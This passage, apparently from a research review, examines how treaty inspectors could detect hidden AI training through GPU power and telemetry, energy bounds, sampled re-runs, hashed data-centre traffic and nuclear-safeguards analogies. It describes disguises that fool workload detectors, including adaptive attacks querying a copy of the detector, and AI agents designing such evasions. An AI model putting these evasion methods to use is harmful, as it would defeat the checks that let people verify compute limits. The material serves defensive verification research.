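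The detector caught an average of 92% across all 20 families of disguise in the held-out tests. It would probably do worse against a real cheater, because in those tests it had already learned from the other disguises of the same round. A cheater with a new kind of disguise would first face the detector already in use, so the third column is closer to what would happen. In the third round, that detector caught only about half.

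The hardest family, at 43%, combined large amounts of inference with light fine-tuning, which changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Such fine-tuning can adapt an existing model but would be a poor way to build a new one.

Gargiulo and Kulp also found that light fine-tuning mixed with inference was the hardest disguise to detect. When they held out the tested disguise from the data used to build their detector, it caught at least 99% of the training under the other three disguises, but only 48% to 88% under this one. The optimiser update took up about 1% of each recording, too little to shift measurements averaged over five seconds. They then added a rule to detect the brief drop in power, and detection rose to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule after studying this disguise, the 98% is not a true held-out result. Every training recording also contained at least one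 complete update, which a five-second sample of a real run might not.

Training spread over several chips was much easier to catch. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of it in the held-out tests, partly because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns. A run large enough to matter to a treaty needs many chips, and the two researchers conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". Their largest test used eight chips in one machine, so the conclusion depends on the patterns remaining visible across thousands of chips.

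They call the fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. An online post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, replies that this is the normal case, because two rival states would each insist on examining the detector before signing and neither would need to steal it. The post suggests publishing the method but keeping the timing of measurements and the choice of samples secret. If it is right, treaty designers should plan for the last row of the table.

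### Readings that the operator cannot fake

Rahman and Tajdari's conclusion holds only if the chip's telemetry can be trusted. An operator who controls the chip's software can report false readings or replay those of an earlier, permitted job. To prevent this, the hardware would have to protect the readings at their source, sign them before they are sent to inspectors, and stop anyone from replacing the monitoring software. Nvidia's chips do not yet protect their telemetry in this way.

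*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what inspectors could measure without trusting the chip or its host computer. The method times calculations and memory accesses, which slow down when other work competes for the chip. These timings are evidence of how heavily the chip is being used, which is less informative than knowing what kind of work it is doing.

An external probe avoids the problem, because the operator has to change the work itself to change the current. But inspectors would need physical access to the chips, probably a permanent presence on site, and a way to protect the probe from interference. Rahman has planned a follow-up with external sensors because of the weaknesses in telemetry. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page on the funding site Manifund, lists equipment including a thermal camera, microphones,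 and temperature and magnetic sensors. The listed sensing equipment costs less than $2,000, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Outside measurements can also expose disguises that chip readings miss. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer connected to a smart plug. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. Some disguises widened the gap to 180–230 watts because they kept the computer's main processor busy.

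### Learning what the operator declared

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that learns only the declared work, instead of learning from examples of cheating, and raises an alarm at anything else. To evade it, a cheater has to make training resemble one particular kind of permitted work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

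Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 running a small language model. The declared work was processing prompts, generating replies and idling. The detector scores each five-second window by how unusual it is, and Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of a separate set of recordings of declared work fell below it. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

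On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training among the replies, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted those as caught.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating replies, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously while the chip ran undeclared non-AI software, so inspectors would have to ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

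The method depends on the reference, which is the set of recordings of declared work that the detector learns from and that Kimpson used to set the threshold. If inspectors leave out one kind of declared work, the monitor raises alarms whenever that work runs, so they will notice the mistake. A reference that has training mixed into it is more dangerous. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, detection of one hidden run fell from 100% to zero, with no extra alarms to warn the inspectors. The monitor still flagged training that ran openly, so a simple test with known training would not have revealed the fault.

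Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with training that resembles the disguises they fear. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Nuclear inspectors who compare warheads with a template similarly have to establish first that the template is genuine.

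A commercial operator would be harder to monitor than this chip because it might run many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to include every kind of work. *ShadowScope* (2025), a system for checking that a chip is running the intended program, divides its reference into short segments and checks each one separately, so that ordinary variations in timing cause fewer errors. But it relies on markers that the monitored software emits, and a treaty version would have to stop the operator from faking them.

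Inspectors can also check a declaration by repeating some of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running inference on a random sample of prompts, or re-running training between two saved versions of a model. If the results did not match, a cheater could blame small rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes much of that excuse by showing that a re-run of inference can match the original bit for bit, if the inspector knows the relevant details of how it ran. A match confirms the declared result, but does not show that the chip did nothing else.

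### Detectors in unfamiliar surroundings

Kimpson also tried two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. Both had learned from the same type of chip. One caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every window of prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. Prompt reading was the only kind of inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, so a detector can misclassify even a kind of work it learned from when someone else runs another model.

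Rahman and Tajdari had more success applying a detector to new types of chip. A detector that had learned from eight of their chip models recognised undisguised training on the ninth with at least 99% accuracy. However, a detector that had learned from a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so inspectors would need recordings from a wide range of hardware. The 99% result is also weak evidence of how a detector would handle unfamiliar software, because the same two researchers chose both the workloads it learned from and those it was tested on.

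A detector that learns what declared work looks like on the monitored chip does not have to transfer from one chip to another, but it requires the operator's cooperation at the start. Inspectors could use it to flag undeclared work, and use a second detector that has learned from examples of training to help decide which alarms to pursue first.

### From one chip to a whole data centre

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. Across 100,000 chips, that rate would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. For the whole data centre to average one a day, each chip would have to average one in about 270 years.

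Inspectors can avoid most of this by pooling alarms, because a large training run affects many chips together. At 11,400 false alarms an hour, about 190 chips would raise one in an average minute. If their errors were independent, more than 260 would do so in the same minute only about once in four years. Inspectors could therefore ignore any minute with 260 alarms or fewer and still notice a hidden run that started on 260 chips at once. Even if only half of those chips raised an alarm, the total would reach about 320. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because a software update or a surge in demand could change the power use of thousands of chips together.

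A meter on the whole building combines the chips' power draw automatically and requires far fewer instruments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests this in simulation. The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each rhythm in each frame. It then looks for the strongest rhythm that changes only gradually between frames, since a real training rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings a second, so a utility's smart meter, which takes one every 15 minutes, would be far too slow.

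A false alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window means about three false alarms a day at every site. The study reduces false alarms by keeping a running score, which starts at 1. If only a fraction p of innocent windows look at least as suspicious as the latest one, the score is multiplied by 1/(2√p). A window in the most suspicious 1% multiplies the score by at least 5, while a typical window multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000, and five windows in the most suspicious 1% in a row are enough to get there from the starting score. For an innocent site the multiplier averages one, so the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the inspectors watch. This limit assumes that an innocent site's windows are independent of one another.

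The strongest disguise in the simulation hid 73% of five-minute windows. It kept 13% of the disguised runs hidden for a full day, or 288 windows. Practically none would have stayed hidden that long if each window were an independent chance of detection. Some runs had rhythms that the disguise concealed in nearly every window, so watching for longer added little.

The meter also detects a rhythm rather than training itself. In further simulations, five loads that did not train a model set off every version of the detector at least 97% of the time. They included a power controller's cycle and customer requests arriving at regular intervals. An operator might also install batteries to smooth a data centre's demand for the sake of the grid, and these could remove the rhythm unless inspectors placed a meter between the batteries and the chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves small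 training runs unrestricted, so inspectors who detected training would still have to find out how large the run was.

How well any of this would work at a real site is uncertain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham based their simulated training on published measurements, but they built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with measured power.

### The price of a disguise

A disguise usually slows training or makes it less effective. The table converts the measured losses into the number of chips a cheater would need to finish in the same time.

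| Disguise | Study | Chips needed, compared with open training | How often caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging, slowing or diluting the work | Gargiulo and Kulp | 1.4 to 2.3 times | At least 99% when held out |
| Light fine-tuning mixed with inference | Gargiulo and Kulp | 1.5 to 3.3 times | 48–88% when held out, at least 98% with the added rule |
| Varying the amount of work in each step | *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | 1.9 to 3.7 times | 27–45% of five-minute windows, at least 87% of runs within a day |
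| Adding irregular pauses | *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | 2.6 to 4.8 times | 76–88% of five-minute windows |

The disguises in the first two rows reduce training speed by 28% to 69%. The third does not slow the chips, but the model learns less from the same text. In trials with a very small model, reaching the same quality took 93% to 267% more computing. Nobody has measured that increase on a large model.

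The illegal run worked out earlier would need 260 H100s, costing $8 million. These disguises would raise that to about 360 to 1,240 chips, costing $11 million to $38 million, which a government could easily afford. For a run a hundred times larger, the disguises would add about $300 million to $3 billion, and the cheater would have to divert tens of thousands more chips from their declared work.

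A cheater could instead accept a longer run. A three-month run would take roughly four to fourteen months, in most cases longer than the four and a half months that Parshall considers worthwhile at today's pace of progress. The delay would matter much less if a treaty had slowed progress everywhere.

The measurements may also overstate the overhead of disguising training for some operators. Gargiulo and Kulp filled the gaps between training steps with otherwise useless inference. A company with real customers could use their requests as cover and be paid for them. The online post on the white-box case makes a broader objection, that high overhead deters operators seeking profit but not those with other motives, because "they can pay and they can wait". For such a cheater, the extra time matters mainly because it gives inspectors more opportunities to detect the run.

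### Training that resembles inference

The difference these detectors rely on may be shrinking. Developers now improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the time goes into generating the attempts, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), and generating an attempt is inference. A chip that only generated attempts could match a declaration that it was writing replies to customers. Inspectors could not tell from its power draw that other chips were using its output to update a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two workloads converge.

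Inspectors would then have to find out where the outputs went. Re-running samples also becomes harder. Baker and colleagues note that one safeguard against forged training records is to fix a random order for the data in advance, which is impossible when the model generates the data during training.

Another option is to make large-scale training impractical on chips declared for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of, for example, 128 chips. Customers' prompts and replies are small enough to pass, but groups that train a model together must exchange far more data. Inspectors could check the connections without interpreting power signals. The limit would hinder reinforcement learning less, because the attempts a model generates are no larger than ordinary replies.

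### Who designs the disguises

One to three researchers carried out each of the four studies, so detection and evasion have been tested against each other only on a small scale. Rahman and Tajdari built all their disguises with a standard programming framework and did not try customised low-level code. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector or include the light fine-tuning that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier chip studies.

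There seems to be no published study in which AI agents designed the disguises or detectors to resist them. The closest is the set of grid tests in Parshall's appendices, which Claude largely produced. Yet the problem suits AI agents well. The code from the telemetry study and the recordings from both current-probe studies are public, and an agent with a copy of a detector would learn within seconds whether an attempt had worked. In the fifth round of their contest, Rahman and Tajdari let a training program query a copy of the detector while the program ran. Such attacks evaded the existing detector up to 94% of the time, until the researchers retrained it.

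Inspectors could use agents in the same way to invent disguises themselves. Whether inspectors or cheaters gained more would depend on how many different disguises preserve most of the training speed. Inspectors' agents could find nearly all of them in advance if there are only a few, but if there are many, a cheater's agents could keep finding new ones, and each would often succeed the first time it was used.

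Researchers could measure whether AI helps inspectors more than cheaters by having one team of AI agents train a model to a fixed standard, on chips new to both teams, while a second team tries to detect the training. The most informative result would be how much extra computing the first team needed to stay undetected for a month.

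## How much hidden computing can be ruled out

A workload classifier can fail against a disguise that nobody anticipated. Inspectors can instead estimate how much undeclared computing was possible given the electricity the chips used. Every operation uses energy, so the total electricity used sets a limit, however well the work is disguised. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derive this limit in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and estimate it for the Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor.

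### What an electricity meter can rule out

A chip uses energy for the declared work, for any hidden work, and for overhead, which it uses whatever it calculates. The energy for each kind of work is the number of operations times the energy per operation. Inspectors read the total energy from a meter and know how many operations the operator declared. They know the energy per operation and the overhead only within ranges, because both depend on choices the operator makes. The most important choice is the number format. On the A100, an operation on 32-bit numbers used about 13 times as much energy as one on 8-bit integers.

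Inspectors cannot accuse an operator whose total is no higher than honest work could have produced. If the declared work used less than that, the operator could have used the difference for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues define beta (β) as the largest amount of hidden computing that inspectors cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the chip could do if it ran the declared kind of work at full speed the whole time.

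Energy and time both limit the hidden work. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the spare energy allows at most s × h + b of hidden work, and the spare time allows at most γ × (1 − h). The first limit rises with h and the second falls, so the worst case for inspectors is where they meet:

β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

- **s** is the uncertainty about the energy cost of a declared operation, divided by the lowest cost of a hidden one. For declared work on 16-bit numbers, the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A hidden operation cost at least 0.51, so s is 1.09/0.51, or about 2.14.
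- **b** is the uncertainty about the overhead, 41.2 watts, divided by the power that hidden operations would need at the declared work's full speed. That speed is 312 trillion operations a second, which at 0.51 picojoules each takes 159 watts, so b is about 0.26.
- **γ** (gamma) is how many times faster the chip can run hidden operations than declared ones. The A100 handles 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so γ is 2.

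These values give β* = 2 × 2.40/4.14, or about 1.16. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. The uncertainty about the energy use of those operations then amounts to 143 watts, and the overhead adds 41. The total of 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, which is 1.16 times the full capacity of 312 trillion.

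The bound of 1.16 exceeds 1 because the hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. Serious training would probably need 16-bit numbers, which lowers the bound to 0.66. The 1.16 figure also assumes that everything favours the cheater at once, which may be physically impossible. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a case that hid computing equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the alarm limit. The true worst case under their assumptions is therefore at least that large, so a meter alone is a weak check.

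Extra information shrinks the bound considerably. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What inspectors also know or assume | Bound on hidden computing |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the parts of a language model they measured | 0.071 |
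| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The largest reduction in the bound, almost fivefold, comes from assuming that the cheater wants useful results. The minimum of 0.51 picojoules per operation is the energy used to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing, whereas the language-model layers use at least 2.53. Among the checks that inspectors could carry out, re-running the declared work lowers the bound most, but only if they also know the chip's clock speed, which affects the voltage and so the energy per operation. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. Nobody has a deployable way to measure clock speed independently, though an antenna beside the rack might be able to.

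The researchers took these figures from single A100s whose clocks they could not control, and read the energy from the chip's own counter. An external meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and power conversion, which would widen the ranges. The researchers offer no formula for a whole data centre. If the strictest bound, 0.059, held across 100,000 H100s, inspectors would still have to allow for hidden work equal to 5,900 chips running at full speed. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in two days, and 10^26 in about six and a half months.

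Inspectors could rule out more hidden computing at busy sites, because the formula gives zero hidden work when verified work fills the chip (h = 1). In practice, programs rarely reach a chip's rated speed. In the A100 tests, even a program that only multiplied 16-bit numbers reached just 79% of it. If inspectors went by the rated speed, they would have to allow for hidden computing of up to 0.42 of capacity on a chip that had no time for other work.

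Baker and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the chip-hours used with the chip-hours the declared work would need if it ran efficiently. Suppose inspectors think a well-run job can reach 50% of the chips' rated speed, but the declared operations add up to only 40%. A fifth of the chip time is then unexplained, and inspectors cannot tell whether it went to hidden training or inefficient programming. Baker and colleagues conclude that such outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

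### Re-running a sample of the declared work

All these calculations assume that the declared work really ran. An operator could invent records of customers' requests and use the chips for training instead. Re-running a random sample of the records would expose this, even if they looked plausible.

The earlier obstacle was that re-running a model often gives different answers even when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the most likely next token (a word or part of one). Models usually pick tokens partly at random, which adds more variation. In *DiFR*, the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers, so little besides rounding can cause a difference, and more than 98% of the tokens match.

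The method adds no overhead for the operator. It also takes the inspector relatively little computing, because a model can process a finished answer several times faster than it can write one. The method needed only 300 tokens of output to identify almost perfectly which operators had substituted a compressed version of the model. A compressed model needs less computing, so an operator under a treaty could declare the full version, run the compressed one, and use the time saved for something else.

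A matching result does not prove that the operator did the work as described. Baker and colleagues point out that the record must also be hard to produce in any other way. A cheater might join records from different training runs, or choose data that leads to a prepared result. Random starting values and the random data order mentioned earlier make such forgeries much harder, but researchers have done only limited testing of these defences.

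Padding is a more difficult problem because the declared work is real but needs less computing than the operator claims. Inspectors can limit repeated jobs and look for calculations that serve no purpose. Baker and colleagues consider the second check harder and suggest that an AI model could help by reading the code. But a cheater could also use AI to write wasteful code that looks purposeful, so AI could help both sides here.

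The inspector also needs somewhere to re-run the computations. One option is a trusted cluster, where the inspector supplies and secures the computers and the inspected state allows little more than a verdict to leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that security may fall short of this in practice, and that the models and data could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

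A zero-knowledge proof would avoid handing over the data, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce a proof for each token from a fairly small model. For now, re-running the computation is the practical choice, and states would have to accept the risk to their secrets.

### Fixing the record before choosing the sample

Random checks work only if the operator cannot rewrite a record after learning that the inspector has chosen it. A cryptographic commitment prevents such rewriting. The operator runs each record through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of digits called a hash, and gives the inspector only the hash. Nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same hash. Later the inspector picks records at random, and the operator must produce records that match their hashes.

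The formula for finding at least one of many hidden sites also applies to false records. If a fraction f of the records is false, k checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips uses 260 of them for the illegal run worked out earlier and covers them with false records. Then f is 0.26%, and about 1,150 checks give a 95% chance of finding a false record. The number of checks depends on the share of records that are false, so a site ten times larger with the same share would need no more checks.

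Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared re-running random segments with statistical detection. They fabricated training runs by replaying genuine statistics, and none of the detectors they tried could tell these runs from real ones. Re-running caught the fabrications about as often as the formula predicts. The formula holds only if the choice of segments stays secret until the operator has committed the whole run.

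The full procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because the inspector first trains a reference model. The random checks took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. But the models had at most 500,000 parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to the computing needed to check a leading model.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic models but covered only post-training, the further training of an existing model. It first measured how much honest results differ between types of chip, then rejected any result outside that range. None of the five kinds of cheating tested succeeded, including one designed with knowledge of the check. The system added 14.3% to the computing required, not counting the initial measurements. Keeping records only every 2,000 steps reduced storage almost 2,000-fold.

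Honest work failed the check less than 0.5% of the time when the set-up stayed fixed. At 0.5%, the 1,150 checks in the example would produce about six false alarms and only three real ones. To find a violation that small, inspectors need re-runs that match exactly, like the bit-for-bit re-runs of inference described earlier.

Su and colleagues also designed their system for a commercial dispute. It relies partly on the operator losing a deposit if caught, which would hardly deter a government seeking a military lead. It assumes that most members of the checking committee are honest, and it does not keep the disputed data private. A treaty could reuse the commitments and random checks but would need its own penalties and a trusted cluster. Even with good checks, a commitment covers only what the operator chose to record.

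### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A hidden training run is of limited use if nobody can get the model out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore proposes to hash all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the operator cannot leave any of it out. The operator stores the data, and the inspector receives only the hashes. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator must show in a trusted facility that declared work produced the matching data. With 3,200 checks, the inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1% of the records.

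The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters in the optical fibres give each side a copy of the signals, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. A gateway also evens out the timing of the traffic and overwrites unused fields, because either could carry a secret message. An inspector could guess a very short piece of text by hashing every likely possibility, so the paper recommends hashing longer pieces.

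The paper estimates that storing a year's outgoing data from a site with 100,000 chips would require about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the site's cost. The true figure should be much lower, because the estimate assumes extremely inefficient storage. The paper also estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but nobody has yet tested the complete design on hardware.

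Its central assumption is that the data centre has no other connection to the outside world. The gateway cannot detect hidden cables, radio transmitters or people carrying drives out, so inspectors would have to watch the building for them.

An attacker could still smuggle some information out in the model's ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker could hide there if inspectors re-ran the replies on a separate trusted server. For one model with 30 billion parameters, this check cut the amount to less than 0.5% of what the replies could otherwise carry. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

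A large data centre sends out far more data. By the fingerprinting paper's calculation from the same measurements, 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-runs would prevent most of this leakage, which depends on small differences that inspectors would otherwise have to tolerate. The operator would have to log details such as the software version and which requests the chips processed together, and the inspector would need identical hardware or an accurate simulation of it.

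Hidden work that stays inside the site is harder to stop. A cheater could train a model and use it for research there, then send out only the conclusions. A description of a better training algorithm might fit on a few pages, too little data for any practical traffic limit to block. To prevent this, inspectors would also have to account for the chips' time or monitor the connections between them.

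### When better disguises stop helping

Better AI does not help a cheater predict a fair random draw or find a second record with the same hash. If inspectors re-run work exactly, seal the site and account for nearly all the chips' time, disguising work more convincingly gains the cheater very little. The remaining ways to cheat are padding the declared work, tampering with the equipment and using sites that inspectors do not know about. AI could help with the first two, but inspectors can reduce both risks by requiring simple code and simple devices that both sides can examine.

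The acceptable margin of error also depends on the size of the violation. A margin of a few per cent at a large data centre is tolerable if the treaty bans only projects that need tens of thousands of chips, but far too wide if the treaty sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

None of these methods reveals an undeclared site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that checks on known chips remain fairly robust as a treaty's limit falls, because they monitor each chip individually, but that the search for hidden sites does not. Strict checks at declared data centres would therefore give a determined cheater more reason to build an undeclared one.

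## Declarations and records: anomaly detection against falsification

Counting chips and re-running samples of their work both test what a state has declared, and a state that plans to cheat will write its declaration with those tests in mind. The IAEA has dealt with this problem for decades. As Krawec explains, about once a year its analysts compare what the state reports, what the agency's own inspectors and instruments collect, and information from outside sources such as news, scientific papers and other governments. They then judge whether the state has kept its obligations. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 verification visits, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

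### How inspectors test a state's account

Most of what a state reports about its nuclear material comes in inventory change reports, which cover a month at most. These reports list material that enters or leaves an accounting area, changes caused by nuclear processes, and batches that the operator splits or combines (Mummah, Jackson and colleagues, 2024, *Advanced Algorithms for Scrutiny of Mandatory State Reports Declarations to the IAEA*). When one plant ships fuel to another, the first should report an exit and the second an entry of the same amount. Altering only one report therefore creates a mismatch. A state can alter both, so inspectors also measure the material.

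Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 780. It should then hold 120. If inspectors find only 117, the missing 3 kilograms could be due to theft or measurement error. Suppose measurement errors in the balance have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. An alarm set at 4.7 kilograms would go off by mistake in 1% of balances. It would have a 95% chance of catching a theft of 8 kilograms, roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. At a plant ten times the size, with errors and an alarm threshold ten times as large, the same theft would set off the alarm less than 3% of the time.

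Inspectors at large plants therefore depend heavily on cameras and seals, which show whether anyone moved material between visits. Open sources help inspectors check whether a state's declaration is complete. For example, a scientific paper might describe work at a laboratory that the state never declared.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems. This is only modest evidence that those systems work, because they faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and nobody can count unnoticed attempts. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the inspectors' powers.

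### What AI does in nuclear inspections now

The clearest measured gain is in reviewing camera footage. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that cut the number of events needing close manual review from 700 to 11 over six months. Euratom inspectors, who check nuclear sites across the European Union, are now introducing it. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because the relevant objects and activities differ from plant to plant. It combines an existing vision model with a small classifier that learns from examples labelled by inspectors.

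The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says the tool still spots everything that matters. This is weak evidence that the tool would catch a theft, because six months of footage from a law-abiding plant contain few events that matter and probably no thefts.

Other tools need fewer examples. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States gave the IAEA a program that learns only what normal footage looks like and flags anything else, according to Evans (2024), in *Safeguards applications*. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets reviewers search surveillance pictures by typing what they want to find. In a trial during a training exercise, the software processed the pictures overnight.

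The IAEA's document database, the Open Source Information System, collects news, government publications, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and uses AI to predict how relevant each one is. Analysts then confirm or discard each item by hand. Krawec reports that they spend between five minutes and an hour a day on this.

AI can also monitor the nuclear material itself. Huang, Evans and colleagues, in *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking*, trained a program on simulated readings from 63 points in a plant that recycles nuclear fuel. The program predicts the next reading at each point and treats a large error as a sign that material may be missing. They tested it on three kinds of loss, using 30 examples of each and 30 of normal operation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored at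 least 0.99 even with the noisiest readings, while the best of three rival methods scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

With only 30 normal examples, each covering nine months, the actual false alarm rate could be nearly 10% even if the program had flagged none of them. A real plant would also be harder to monitor than a simulated one. Evans reports that machine learning can reduce the need for expensive laboratory measurements, but only with particular sensor calibration and experimental set-ups. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* warns that laboratory tests often lack the complications of real data, and that scores are inflated when information about the test cases leaks into the design. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the sensor readings were authentic. A thief could use a program that predicts normal readings well to generate substitutes for the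 real ones.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the report of a workshop with 30 outside experts, states that AI already saves effort in reviewing footage and ranking documents, but cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state.

### Telling earthquakes from nuclear tests

The organisation that monitors nuclear testing has a different advantage, because its main evidence does not come from the suspected state's records. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and a network of about 300 stations around the world monitors for these waves and other traces. The organisation's data centre has developed a program called NET-VISA, which works out the set of events that best explains the signals at all the stations together. This matters because, according to *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion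 Monitoring* (2023), the automatic list of events is the first product that would show a suspicious explosion. Human analysts still review the list. An early press report, NDTV's *New software being used to detect nuclear tests*, said the method could cut missed events by 60% compared with the original system.

Once an event is detected, its cause still has to be identified. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that the organisation also uses machine learning to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests, combining seismic data with measurements of sound waves in the air and sea and of radioactive particles. Nuclear explosions are rare, so researchers have added old seismograms to the training data for such programs.

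A state could falsify the data from a station on its own territory, but the waves would still reach stations elsewhere, at times that depend on each station's distance from the event. To hide a test this way, the state would have to corrupt instruments in many countries. Forbidden computing sends out no comparable signal. Its heat and power draw, described in earlier sections, are much more local, and a government can control most of the instruments that measure them.

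### What an AI declaration would contain

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. A public database of open-source information about AI seems the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. Voluntary reporting comes next. Developers already publish documents on their new models' capabilities and risks, and they could add summaries of their computing use, incident reports and safety test results.

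The closest equivalent to a nuclear inventory is a hardware inventory report, a confidential list of all the equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates this the least feasible of the three for now, since it needs an international body with the power to demand it. But it would be the most useful for verification, because it covers much more than chips and its parts have to be consistent with one another.

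| Declared item | What inspectors could compare it with | Example of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory records, earlier reports, a count on site | Chips that left the factory but never arrived |
| Host processors, server boards, memory | The number of AI chips | More servers than the declared chips need |
| Networking equipment | The declared use of the site | Links built for large training runs at a site declared for inference |
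| Cooling systems | Electricity use, thermal images | More heat than the declared chips could produce |
| Summaries of computing use | Chip-hours, re-runs of sampled work | Chip time that no declared job explains |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them and the records should balance with no allowance for measurement error. But an operator could hide diverted chips by reporting them as broken. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips normally scraps 2% of them a year, or 2,000. An operator who wants 260 chips for the illegal run worked out earlier could report scrapping 2,260.

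If inspectors knew the site's true failure rate, they would notice the false number, because chance alone would typically move the total by only about 45. But failure rates differ between sites, chip models and cooling systems, so 2.26% would not look suspicious. Better software would not help much, because the false number is well within the range that honest sites report. A simple rule that a chip counts as scrapped only after an inspector has checked its identity and watched someone destroy it would help more.

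### Records invented to agree

*Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the Biological Weapons Convention published by the US National Defense University (DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano, 2025), argues that AI serves both sides. The AI that watches for unusual outbreaks can also be used to work out what such a system would miss. A state could generate false public health data to hide where an outbreak began, invent an outbreak to waste other countries' time, or fabricate evidence that a rival had broken the convention. The essay offers no measurements and does not establish which side gains more. But several of its remedies, such as testing waste water, soil and air, rely on physical samples that generated data cannot change.

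Falsified records under an AI treaty would probably be of three kinds: logs of computing work that never happened, supporting documents such as maintenance reports, and sensor or camera feeds that the operator has replayed or generated. The forged shipping papers described earlier belong to the second kind.

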